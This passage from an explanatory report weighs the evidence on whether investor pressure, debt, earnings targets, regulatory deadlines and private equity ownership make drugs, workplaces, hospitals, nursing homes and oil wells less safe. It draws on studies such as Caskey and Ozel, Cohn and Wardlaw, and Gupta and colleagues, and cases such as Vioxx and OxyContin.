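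Ball and co-authors have since compared generics made in India with American-made ones that had the same active ingredient and form and were taken the same way. Patients had over 50% more serious adverse events (harmful reactions that doctors or others report to the FDA) with the Indian versions. The difference was greatest for older drugs, which have the lowest profit margins. According to ThePrint, the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, a trade group, objected that such reports don't prove a drug caused the harm. Ball replies that flaws in the reports should affect drugs from both countries equally and so can't explain the difference. That is plausible but unproven, since people may be quicker to blame a drug if they distrust its maker.

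The FDA used to give Indian drug factories weeks or months of notice before an inspection, then tried unannounced visits in a pilot programme. The odds that the same factories would receive the worst rating rose by almost 250%. If 10% had received that rating with notice, for instance, about 28% would have received it without notice. Many of these factories evidently tidied up when they knew inspectors were coming.

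None of this evidence isolates the influence of investors. A family that owns a generic drug maker faces the same low prices as a listed company and can hide poor quality just as easily. In experiments by Ball and colleagues, consumers and pharmacists preferred drugs with a five-star quality rating from India or China over American drugs with three stars. Published ratings could therefore make quality profitable for any owner.

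### Regulators in a hurry

Regulators can also be under pressure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA has promised to decide on most applications by a deadline, later set at ten months, or six for priority drugs. Investors benefit because faster approval means earlier sales. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

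The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, added that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's records had errors too. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of the other 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors in the records could change the result.

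Two 2017 studies tested the idea again and got different results. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues) found more safety problems among drugs approved near the deadline. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings* (Schick, Miller and colleagues) found no such link.

| Study | Drugs | Safety problems counted | Drugs approved near the deadline |
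|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | Withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications | 1.9 times the rate of problems |
| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from late 1997 and launched before 2010 | Withdrawals and new boxed warnings | No significant difference |

The two teams counted different things. Almost half of the problems in Downing and colleagues' data were safety communications, which are often less serious than a boxed warning. Schick and colleagues also left out biologics (drugs made from living cells), which, in the first study, had more problems than other drugs. Schick and colleagues were FDA officials, who had an interest in the result but also better access to the records.

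The deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers probably take longest over the drugs that worry them, and those drugs would be riskier no matter when the FDA approved them. Downing and colleagues found fewer than half as many problems with drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which suggests that the agency reviews easy cases quickly.

Cohen and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by studying when drugs were approved. About 15% of American approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, compared with the 8% or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In Europe and Asia, the proportion was 21%. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in Asia, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators try to finish pending applications before a holiday. Drugs approved in December had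 about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in other months of the same year. In years when December was especially busy, the drugs approved that month did even worse.

Companies might have caused this pattern by timing the submission of their weakest drugs so that decisions fell in December. Cohen and colleagues checked this by using submission dates to work out when each American decision was due, and found that drugs due for a decision in December had no more reports than other drugs. The December drugs were also no more novel than others. However, popular drugs attract more reports simply because more people take them. The American results held up when the researchers adjusted for each drug's market size, but they lacked such data for Europe.

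Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They multiply 77 December approvals by 1,200 reports per drug, count 20% of the total as extra reports due to rushing, and assume that 7.6% of those are deaths. The estimate is very rough because it assumes that the drug caused every extra reported death. Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are normally too cautious, faster approvals could help more patients than they hurt. Hasty decisions about drugs don't always start with a company's investors, since regulators also rush approvals before holidays such as Thanksgiving.

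### Vioxx and OxyContin

Two of the worst American drug disasters involved companies with opposite kinds of owner. Merck, a listed company, began selling the arthritis painkiller Vioxx in 1999, after the FDA approved it at its review deadline, according to *Deadlines may affect drug safety*. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published the next year, 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, an older painkiller. The article left out three of the 20. Merck said those three heart attacks came after the trial's cut-off date for counting heart problems, and argued that naproxen had protected the hearts of the patients who took it.

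This was possible, because the trial had no placebo group. But Merck kept promoting Vioxx while the question was open, and in 2001 the FDA reprimanded the company for playing down the danger. The FDA could not then order a company to change a label, and the two sides did not agree on new wording about heart risks until April 2002. In 2004 a placebo-controlled trial found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

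Vioxx earned Merck about $2.5 billion in 2003. On the day Merck withdrew the drug, shareholders lost about ten times that amount, and the company later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits. As with Boeing, shareholders eventually lost far more than Merck gained by waiting.

Purdue Pharma was owned by branches of the Sackler family and had no outside shareholders. It launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996 with a label saying that the tablet's slow release "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", although Purdue had no clinical trial to support this. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction, and Purdue pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020.

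The company rewarded sales as aggressively as any listed firm. In 2001 its sales representatives earned average bonuses of $71,500 on top of average salaries of $55,000, according to the physician Art Van Zee. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that representatives who are paid so much for sales, and nothing for turning away a doctor who prescribes too freely, will focus on sales and neglect to turn such doctors away.

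Purdue also shows how owners can make a firm judgment-proof. After the 2007 guilty plea, the Sacklers withdrew about $11 billion, which reduced the company's assets by 75%, according to a 2024 Supreme Court ruling. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, when it faced thousands of lawsuits. Under a settlement that a judge approved in November 2025, the family must give up the company and pay up to $7 billion. A listed company can also pay out its money before lawsuits arrive, but it must disclose the payments publicly.

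The two cases show that a drug company can do enormous harm whether or not it is listed on a stock exchange. They can't show which kind of owner is more dangerous on average, because both are famous for having ended badly. That would also require counting the listed and family-owned companies that handled a worrying trial result well. The drugs differ too. OxyContin is addictive, so harm to patients could increase its sales, whereas Merck had nothing to gain from patients having heart attacks.

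Comparing Purdue with other opioid makers removes some of that difference. Johnson & Johnson and Teva, both listed, have also agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle lawsuits over their opioid businesses, though they deny wrongdoing. The lawsuits therefore weren't limited to family-owned companies, but they don't show whether the Sacklers took greater risks than a listed company would have taken with the same drug.

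## Do earnings targets and debt raise injuries and recalls across industries?

Most large American employers must record worker injuries, so researchers can compare thousands of factories, shops and warehouses and examine one kind of financial pressure at a time. Injuries are somewhat more common at listed companies that only just meet analysts' profit forecasts, and probably at companies short of cash. Plants released more toxic waste after a court ruling made it easier for their parent companies to avoid clean-up costs. The evidence on stock market listing itself is mixed, since listed firms seem to pollute more than independent private firms but injure fewer workers.

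### Companies that only just meet the forecast

Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can drop when it misses a forecast. eBay's fell 22% when the company missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by a penny, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager whose company is about to miss a forecast can sometimes close the gap by cutting training or asking for overtime.

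Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether pressure to meet earnings expectations leads to more worker injuries. They combined companies' accounts with injury records that OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, collected from 2002 to 2011. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

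At companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, injury rates were about 12% higher than at other companies. According to OHS Insider, one worker in 24 was injured each year at these companies, compared with one in 27 at the others.

Companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that just met them, so poor results alone don't explain the difference. Madsen found the same pattern at airlines close to their profit targets. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were more common where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more.

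The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem less likely to neglect safety when injuries would clearly cost the company money.

The main weakness is that companies don't meet their forecasts at random. A factory with a rush of orders might overwork its staff and also lift the company's profit to the forecast, even if nobody was thinking about the share price. Yearly injury records also can't show whether the injuries happened in the last weeks of a quarter, when the pressure should be greatest.

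### Do analysts make firms less careful?

In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, the opposite of what you might expect if forecasts lead to injuries. They used the same OSHA records, with 31,336 yearly observations from 1,856 companies. Injury rates were 16% lower at a company with heavy coverage (the 75th percentile) than at one with light coverage (the 25th). But that figure comes from a simple comparison of different companies, and the estimated effect varied fourfold depending on what the researchers adjusted for.

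A better test used eight brokerage closures and eight brokerage mergers, through which a company could lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to its own safety. Injuries at the affected workplaces rose by 2.7 per 100 full-time workers relative to similar workplaces, an increase of 33%. With other comparison groups, the increase ranged from 21% to 44%.

These increases are suspiciously large, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A merger typically leaves a company with one fewer analyst covering it, yet the estimated effect is twice the difference between lightly and heavily covered companies in the wider sample.

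Accidents cost shareholders money, so analysts can have this effect even if they don't care about workers. In 2017 a Morgan Stanley analyst praised TE Connectivity, a manufacturer, for reducing its recorded incidents from 0.47 to 0.26 per 100 employees in four years. Bradley and colleagues found that companies covered by more analysts discussed safety more often on calls with investors and were more likely to tie executives' pay to it. The effect of coverage was greatest where unions were weak. The published version, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, adds that the effect was also greater at firms with weak internal governance, so analysts may matter most where companies have little other oversight.

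The two studies are compatible. Bradley and colleagues also tested for Caskey and Ozel's effect and, in all eight versions of the analysis, found more injuries at companies that just met their forecasts. This replication is useful, although it relies on much of the same data. More analysts may discourage neglect in general, while managers are still tempted to cut corners in a year when a forecast is just within reach.

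### Debt and cash

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) studied whether companies have more injuries when they are short of money. It used a separate government survey, with 43,721 yearly records from 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces and 2,251 companies. Its main estimates compare each workplace with itself in different years, so they rely on the 7,918 workplaces that appear more than once.

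When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries were 5.6% more common the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. In industries that rely heavily on buildings and equipment, where neglected maintenance should matter more, all injuries rose by 7.7%. Injuries were correlated with earlier borrowing but not with later borrowing, which is evidence against the cost of injuries driving companies into debt.

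Companies choose how much to borrow, however, and something else that changes at the same time could affect injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw also found no link between injuries and cash reserves or cash flow when they compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety.

The first was a tax holiday in 2004. American companies could bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought home $312 billion. The second was the credit crunch that began in August 2007, which hurt companies with a lot of debt about to fall due. The third was changes in the price of oil. When oil is expensive, an oil producer has more money to spend on its other businesses, such as a chemical plant, so Cohn and Wardlaw examined injuries at those businesses.

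| Event | Effect on cash | Estimated change in injuries | Scaled up to a large change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | More | −2.4% | −8.7% |
| Credit crunch | Less | +2.8% | +11.9% |
| Doubling of the oil price | More | −2.2% | −8.4% |

The last column shows the figures that Cohn and Wardlaw emphasise, which apply to a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets. That change is more than three times the estimated size of the first two shocks. The third column is closer to what Cohn and Wardlaw observed.

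Each test has flaws. In the credit crunch, the affected workplaces were in different industries from the comparison group, and their injury rates were already following a different trend. The oil test includes only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. The tax holiday provides the best comparison, because both groups followed almost identical trends beforehand. But when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within industries, the estimate was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

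The tests are more convincing together because the three events affected largely different companies, so a hidden cause would have to push injuries in the expected direction three times by coincidence. In the tax and oil tests, extra cash also reduced injuries more at companies with more debt, which would have had the most trouble paying for precautions.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies were worth 6.1% less when their injury rates were one standard deviation higher. They estimate that an injury costs a company about $99,000, though they warn that the figure is rough. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, a 2025 study in *Management Science*, also suggests that injuries hurt companies' performance. If so, companies short of cash may be skipping precautions that would have saved them money in the long run. But bad management could cause both the injuries and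 the low value.

Other researchers have found mixed results on debt. Bradley and colleagues found no significant link between debt and injuries. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, which covers private and listed firms, found about 4% more injuries when debt rose by a fifth of a company's assets, but the estimate was only marginally significant. Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations, but their sample was small and they did not follow the same firms through changes in debt.

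The evidence on cash is more consistent. Charles and colleagues found that extra cash reduced injuries at metal mines. Qi's *Building a safer future?* describes a working paper on companies that had to spend money to meet new environmental rules. Safety violations rose at these companies, especially those short of money. Unfamiliar equipment may explain some of the increase, but companies with ample resources made the same transition without putting workers at greater risk.

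### Recalls, and lenders who take control

Debt may also make products less safe. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of default, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Maksimovic and Titman's theory predicts this.

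Kini and colleagues tested whether money problems were the cause by using two events that suddenly reduced cash flow across an industry, and by examining companies with a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began. The last test may share a weakness with Cohn and Wardlaw's, since companies with debt about to fall due can differ from others in many ways. Indebted companies may also put off recalls they can't afford, in which case the true effect of debt on defects is larger than estimated.

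*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after companies broke loan covenants, such as a promise to keep debts below a certain multiple of profits. Breaking a covenant gives lenders the power to demand changes. In theory, they could use that power to prevent some injuries, but the researchers attribute the decline in safety to lenders' pressure to cut costs. However, companies that break covenants are often in trouble already, so safety might have declined anyway.

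### Parent companies that can walk away

A large company can make part of itself judgment-proof by putting a risky plant into a subsidiary. Suppose a subsidiary with $10 million in assets leaves behind a site that costs $43 million to clean up, the average for sites on the American government's priority list. Unless the parent company is liable for the whole bill, it loses at most the $10 million it has in the subsidiary.

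In 1998 the Supreme Court made it easier for parent companies to avoid liability for their subsidiaries' pollution. Some regional appeals courts had held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The ruling changed the law in the regions with broader tests but made little difference where courts already used a narrow one.

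Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two kinds of region, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution, such as waste in landfills, rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. Production and employment did not change significantly. But the affected plants made 15% to 17% fewer process changes to reduce pollution, so the extra waste seems to have come from weaker precautions.

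Akey and Appel's study has the strongest design of the cross-industry studies. They compared plants with the same parent company and plants that used the same chemicals, so a careless parent company or a dirty industry can't explain the result. The ruling also took effect everywhere at once, which avoids the statistical problem that arises when firms change owners in different years. The main weakness is that there are only about a dozen appeals-court regions, and something else might have changed in the affected ones. Pounds of waste are also a crude measure of harm.

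Pollution rose most at the subsidiaries least able to pay and where the parent was close to financial distress, as the judgment-proof theory predicts. But the effect was also stronger at plants with listed parents, which the theory alone doesn't explain. Akey and Appel suggest that executives' pay may be the reason, because the increase came from companies whose managers gained more when the share price became more volatile. Judson Boomhower studied the reverse change among Texas oil producers and found that small firms became more careful when owners had to guarantee payment for damage.

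### Does listing itself make a difference?

Greenhouse gases are a useful test of whether owners will pay to protect others, because almost all of the harm falls on outsiders. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared American companies' emissions from 2007 to 2016. Independent private firms emitted about a third of a standard deviation less than comparable listed firms, while firms owned by private equity funds emitted no less than listed ones. Independent private firms also received fewer penalties from the environmental regulator, though this result was weaker when the researchers matched similar firms.

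The comparison has two serious limits. First, only about 11% of the firms with emissions data were private, and most of the private energy firms were customer-owned cooperatives, which differ from listed firms in purpose as well as ownership. Second, the study compares different firms rather than following the same firm before and after it lists.

Listed firms had higher emissions where investors seemed to put more pressure on short-term earnings, which fits Stein's model. But emissions were lower at firms with more mutual fund ownership, so Shive and Forster suggest that concerned investors may restrain pollution.

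Theorists disagree about what shareholders want. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that people with a tiny stake feel little responsibility for what a company does, so listed firms drift away from moral choices. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* argues the opposite. Someone who owns a whole factory keeps all the money saved by polluting but breathes only a small part of the smoke. A small shareholder breathes just as much smoke but gets much less of the money, so should vote for cleaner production. Shive and Forster's results fit Hart and Zingales's theory better, perhaps because small shareholders rarely get to vote on pollution.

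In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, however, listed firms had fewer workplace injuries than private firms, at 8.4 per 100 full-time workers a year compared with 9.1. The researchers also compared the same workplaces before and after their owners' listing status changed, and estimated that being listed reduced injuries by about 1.4 per 100 workers, or 15% of the private firms' rate. Private employers' poorer record-keeping can't easily explain this, since it would make them look safer. But the estimate is sensitive to the method. One attempt to account for which firms choose to list gave a fall of 5.7 per 100 workers, which is too large to be believable.

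According to the study's abstract, injuries rose more at listed firms than at private ones when local newspapers closed. This fits the researchers' explanation that outsiders watch listed firms more closely. Claire Liang, one of the researchers, explains in Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours* that journalists and regulators have limited time and so focus on the most visible companies.

Listing may add little scrutiny to coal mines, which inspectors already visit often, but much more to other workplaces. That could explain why coal mines became less safe under listed owners while other workplaces became safer. Neither study tested this explanation. But injuries fell after many private equity buyouts of listed companies, which is hard to explain if losing that scrutiny makes firms careless.

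Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist found that listed firms invest less than similar private ones, but this is even less direct evidence about safety. They assume that closely held private firms face less short-term pressure, and they measure investment in general, not precautions. Lower investment could mean that firms neglected equipment or that managers avoided wasteful projects. The result is also disputed. Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard studied individual natural gas projects and found that private firms responded less than listed firms to new opportunities, partly because the private firms had less access to capital.

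Caskey and Ozel, Bradley and colleagues, and Cohn and Wardlaw used data about listed companies. Their studies show how financial pressure varies among those companies, but not whether private ones face less of it. The omission matters because private firms make up 86% of American companies with more than 500 employees, according to Asker and Ljungqvist.

### Publishing safety records

If managers cut safety because investors can't see it, publishing the safety record should help. A 2010 U.S. law offers a way to test this. *Reporting requirements regarding coal or other mine safety* requires mine owners that file reports with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include information about serious safety violations at each mine. The records were already available elsewhere, so the law mainly brought them to investors' attention.

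Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners don't. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a sample of 151 owners and reports that citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the non-SEC mines. These safety gains came with lower productivity. Share prices reacted when companies disclosed citations, which suggests that investors had not been paying full attention to the public records.

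The timing makes the cause uncertain. The law took effect three months after the Upper Big Branch explosion, which happened at a listed company's mine. The disaster may have made investors and managers at other listed companies more cautious even without the new reports.

Disclosure can also work without the stock market, because neighbours, workers and customers can put pressure on a company even when it has no outside shareholders. When the government made thousands of plants publish their toxic emissions, privately owned plants improved faster than others, according to Doshi, Dowell and Toffel. The economist Matthew Johnson found that OSHA press releases about one workplace's violations led other workplaces to follow safety rules better and have fewer injuries.

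### The results compared

The last column rates how well each study separates the pressure it examines from other causes.

| Study | Finding | Direction | Size | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caskey and Ozel | Injuries when a firm just meets its profit forecast | More harm | +12% | Fairly weak: firms don't land on the forecast at random |
| Bradley and colleagues | Injuries when a firm loses analyst coverage | More harm | +33% | Moderate: good natural experiment, but an implausibly large effect |
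| Cohn and Wardlaw | Injuries when debt rises by 22% of assets | More harm | +5.6% | Moderate: follows the same workplaces, but firms choose their debt |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Injuries after a tax windfall | Less harm | −2.4% | Fairly strong: similar earlier trends, and two other events agree |
| Kini and colleagues | Recalls at firms with more debt | More harm | More likely, frequent and severe | Moderate: uses sudden losses of cash, but recalls are partly a choice |
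| Akey and Appel | Toxic ground pollution when parents can avoid clean-up costs | More harm | +5% to +9% | Strong: compares plants with the same parent |
| Shive and Forster | Greenhouse gases at listed firms compared with independent private ones | More harm | About a third of a standard deviation | Weak: few private firms, many of them cooperatives |
| *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* | Injuries under listed ownership | Less harm | −15% | Moderate: follows the same workplaces, but the size is uncertain |
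| Asker and colleagues | Investment at listed firms compared with private ones | Unclear for safety | Substantially lower | Weak as evidence about safety |
| Christensen and colleagues | Citations and injuries when mine owners report safety to investors | Less harm | −11% and −13% | Moderate: a mining disaster came just before the law |

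## Are firms backed by private equity or venture capital less safe?

A private equity fund that buys a listed company usually takes it off the stock exchange, so buyouts can show how safety changes when a company is no longer listed. Worker injuries fell after buyouts of listed companies. But when funds bought nursing homes and hospitals, patients fared worse on several measures, including deaths. Legal scholars argue that venture capital funds push young companies to take risks that could harm other people, but hardly anyone has measured the effect on safety.

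### Injuries after buyouts

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after debt-financed buyouts, although Cohn and Wardlaw had earlier found more injuries at indebted companies. The study covered 395 workplaces of 114 listed American companies that funds bought between 1997 and 2007, and matched each with up to five workplaces of similar size in the same industry. Before the buyouts, there were about 6.7 injuries per 100 workers a year. In the four years afterwards, the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the comparison group, or 11% to 15%.

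The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The fall in injuries began only in the second year, which makes sense if new working methods take time to prevent them. Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer problems, which suggests that the new owners weren't simply reporting fewer injuries. Before the buyouts, inspectors found serious violations in 33% of inspections, and that share fell by 22% to 29% relative to other workplaces.

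Injuries fell less where the buyout added more debt, though this estimate is imprecise. Debt may therefore have done harm that other changes outweighed. Executives told the researchers that the new owners concentrated on "the boring stuff" and collected much more data on daily operations. Some funds accepted lower profits for the first two years, which one former fund executive called a luxury that listed companies don't have. Job cuts were deepest at the workplaces with the fewest injuries. At Garden Ridge Pottery, a retail chain, administrative staff fell from 350 to 60.

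The improvement was greatest at companies that many analysts had followed or whose shareholders had traded often, which fits Stein's account of managers who watch the share price. It fits less well with Bradley and colleagues' finding that injuries rose when companies lost analysts. But losing analysts may matter less in a buyout, because a fund that owns the whole company may monitor managers itself.

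Buyouts of privately held companies brought no clear change in injuries, but the sample had only 108 workplaces. If the difference between listed and privately held companies is real, leaving the stock market may have reduced injuries more than having a private equity owner did. Funds may also have picked listed companies whose operations were easy to improve.

Some companies stayed dangerous under private equity owners. Packers Sanitation, which cleans meat plants and other food factories, had several such owners in turn. After Blackstone bought it in 2018, regulators investigated at least four amputations and three deaths there, according to Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Profit Over Safety* (2022). The group campaigns against private equity, and its count doesn't show how Packers compared with other cleaning firms.

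### Deaths in nursing homes

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity funds bought in 128 deals. They compared these homes with other for-profit homes, so the results show the effect of having a private equity owner rather than another profit-seeking owner. The patients were on Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, and most had come for a short stay after leaving hospital. About one in six died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

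Deaths rose by about 2% when the researchers compared the same homes before and after the deals. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm, so the researchers also used the distance between patients and homes. Patients tend to choose a home nearby (the median distance was 4.8 miles), so where they live partly determines whether they end up in a private equity home. If distance affects survival only through that choice, researchers can use it to estimate the effect of the home itself. With this method, they estimated that deaths rose by 11%, or nearly two extra deaths per 100 patients.

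The gap between 2% and 11% is wide, especially since the simple comparison already adjusted for age and 17 groups of diseases. The larger figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption about distance. Gupta and colleagues kept the 11% estimate in the version published in 2024.

Other changes at the homes make some increase in deaths plausible. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Patients were more likely to lose mobility or report worsening pain. But the homes employed more registered nurses and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients, who depend more on the assistants.

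Private equity funds can make money from a nursing home even if the home's own profit doesn't rise. After the buyouts, interest payments more than tripled, and rent and fees to the new owners also increased, while the homes' reported profit did not change. In 2007 the Carlyle Group bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and ManorCare had to rent them back. ManorCare entered bankruptcy in 2018.

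The industry's defenders say that private equity improves care. Gupta and colleagues quote a 2019 report by the consulting firm EY, which concluded that people in health care saw the funds as a good influence on quality, but the report's conclusion is about opinions rather than patients' outcomes. Other studies offer stronger support. A study of five nursing home chains in Ohio found little decline in quality, although it didn't examine deaths. Another found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they didn't. Two teams found that private equity homes did as well as others, or better, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

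### Complications and deaths in hospitals

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) used Medicare records from 2009 to 2019 to compare 51 hospitals that private equity funds had bought with 259 similar hospitals. After the purchases, complications that patients developed in hospital and that good care can usually prevent, such as falls and infections, rose by 25% relative to the other hospitals. Infections from central lines (tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein) rose by 38%, even though the hospitals inserted 16% fewer lines.

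Such complications are rare, so a 25% increase meant about one extra complication per 2,200 stays. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the hospitals were also admitting somewhat younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere. The difference in deaths had disappeared by 30 days after discharge.

Emergency departments had a worse result. A 2025 study with the same lead author compared 49 private equity hospitals with 293 others and found seven extra deaths per 10,000 emergency visits, a 13% increase, according to Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*. The private equity hospitals had cut emergency department salary spending by 18% relative to the others, which the researchers consider the likely cause. But these hospitals cut intensive care salaries by nearly as much, and the study found no significant difference in intensive care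 deaths, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. Their intensive care units also transferred more patients to other hospitals, which may have hidden some deaths.

Patient ratings of care at hospitals bought by private equity firms also fell further behind ratings at other hospitals with each year after the purchase, according to BIDMC's *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025).

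Zirui Song, who co-wrote both studies of complications and deaths, found with colleagues in 2024 that private equity funds tend to buy the financially healthier hospitals, which can carry more debt. The funds often present these deals as rescues of struggling hospitals that need investment. If that were so, the right comparison would be with hospitals that were running out of money, some of which might have closed without a buyer. Much less is known about doctors' practices, though funds have bought thousands of them. The GAO could not find enough studies to judge how these purchases affect quality, according to ACEP's *New Analyses Highlight Gaps and Emerging Risks of Health Care Consolidation*.

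### Pollution from oil and gas wells

*Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (Bellon, 2022) offers an explanation for these conflicting results, which is that private equity owners pursue profit harder than most owners, so they take more care where harm costs the firm a lot and less where it costs the firm little.

Bellon studied 166,279 American wells fracked between 2010 and 2021. Fracking means pumping water and chemicals, some of them toxic, underground to crack the rock. Because the same company often drills in several states, Bellon could compare its wells under strict and lax enforcement in the same year. Under private equity ownership, companies used 25% less of the toxic chemicals in states with above-average enforcement. They made no such reduction when a fund only financed the wells and had no control over management.

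The opposite happened when regulation became less likely. The federal government had planned new fracking rules for federal and Native American land, but a court blocked them in 2016 and the Trump administration withdrew them in 2017. On that land, private equity companies increased their use of toxic chemicals by about 40% relative to their wells elsewhere. This is good evidence that the owners respond to legal risk, since the land boundaries were drawn long before fracking began.

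Shive and Forster found that firms backed by private equity emitted no less greenhouse gas than listed firms. Bellon's theory may explain this too, because American companies rarely had to pay for those emissions.

A fund can also avoid some of the costs if its company goes bankrupt. Public Citizen's *Private Profits, Public Risks* estimates that taxpayers could have to pay nearly $384 million to clean up almost 2,700 wells that private equity companies operate on federal and tribal land. Public Citizen is a campaign group, and its estimate is of potential rather than actual losses. Other small drillers can also leave wells behind.

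### Why do buyouts help in some industries and hurt in others?

| Study | Comparison | Change under private equity |
|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | 395 workplaces of listed firms, each matched with up to five others | Injuries down 11% to 15% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1,674 nursing homes and other for-profit homes | Deaths up 11% |
| Kannan and colleagues | 51 hospitals and 259 others | Complications up 25%, no change in deaths after 30 days |
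| 2025 hospital study | 49 hospitals and 293 others | Emergency deaths up 13%, no clear change in intensive care |
| Bellon | Wells of the same firms under different legal risks | Toxic chemicals down 25% under strict enforcement, up 40% when the threat of regulation fell |

Liability explains part of this pattern. An injured factory worker can claim compensation, but the family of a frail nursing home patient who dies may never learn that better care would have prevented the death. The hospital results fit less well, because complications rose even though patients can sue and Medicare pays less to hospitals with many complications. The Medicare penalty may be too small to matter, since it cuts payments by only 1% and applies only to the worst-performing 25% of hospitals.

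The way customers pay matters too. Government programmes provide about 75% of a nursing home's revenue, at a fixed daily rate that doesn't depend on quality. Medicare pays roughly $515 a day, while an extra day of care costs the average home about $160. Filling a bed with a Medicare patient is therefore very profitable, but giving that patient another hour of attention brings in no extra revenue. Quality fell mainly at homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare.

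A nursing home that neglects its patients may also lose few customers. Most patients can't easily compare homes, and earlier research found that they respond little or not at all to published quality ratings. A diner who gets food poisoning, by contrast, can complain and go elsewhere. Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen found that restaurants had fewer health violations after private equity buyouts.

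Safety also depends on which costs the new owner can cut. A manufacturer can cut office staff without making its machines more dangerous, but cutting staff in a nursing home or an emergency department can harm care because the staff provide it. No study has tested this explanation across industries, though it fits both the safer workplaces and the understaffed hospitals.

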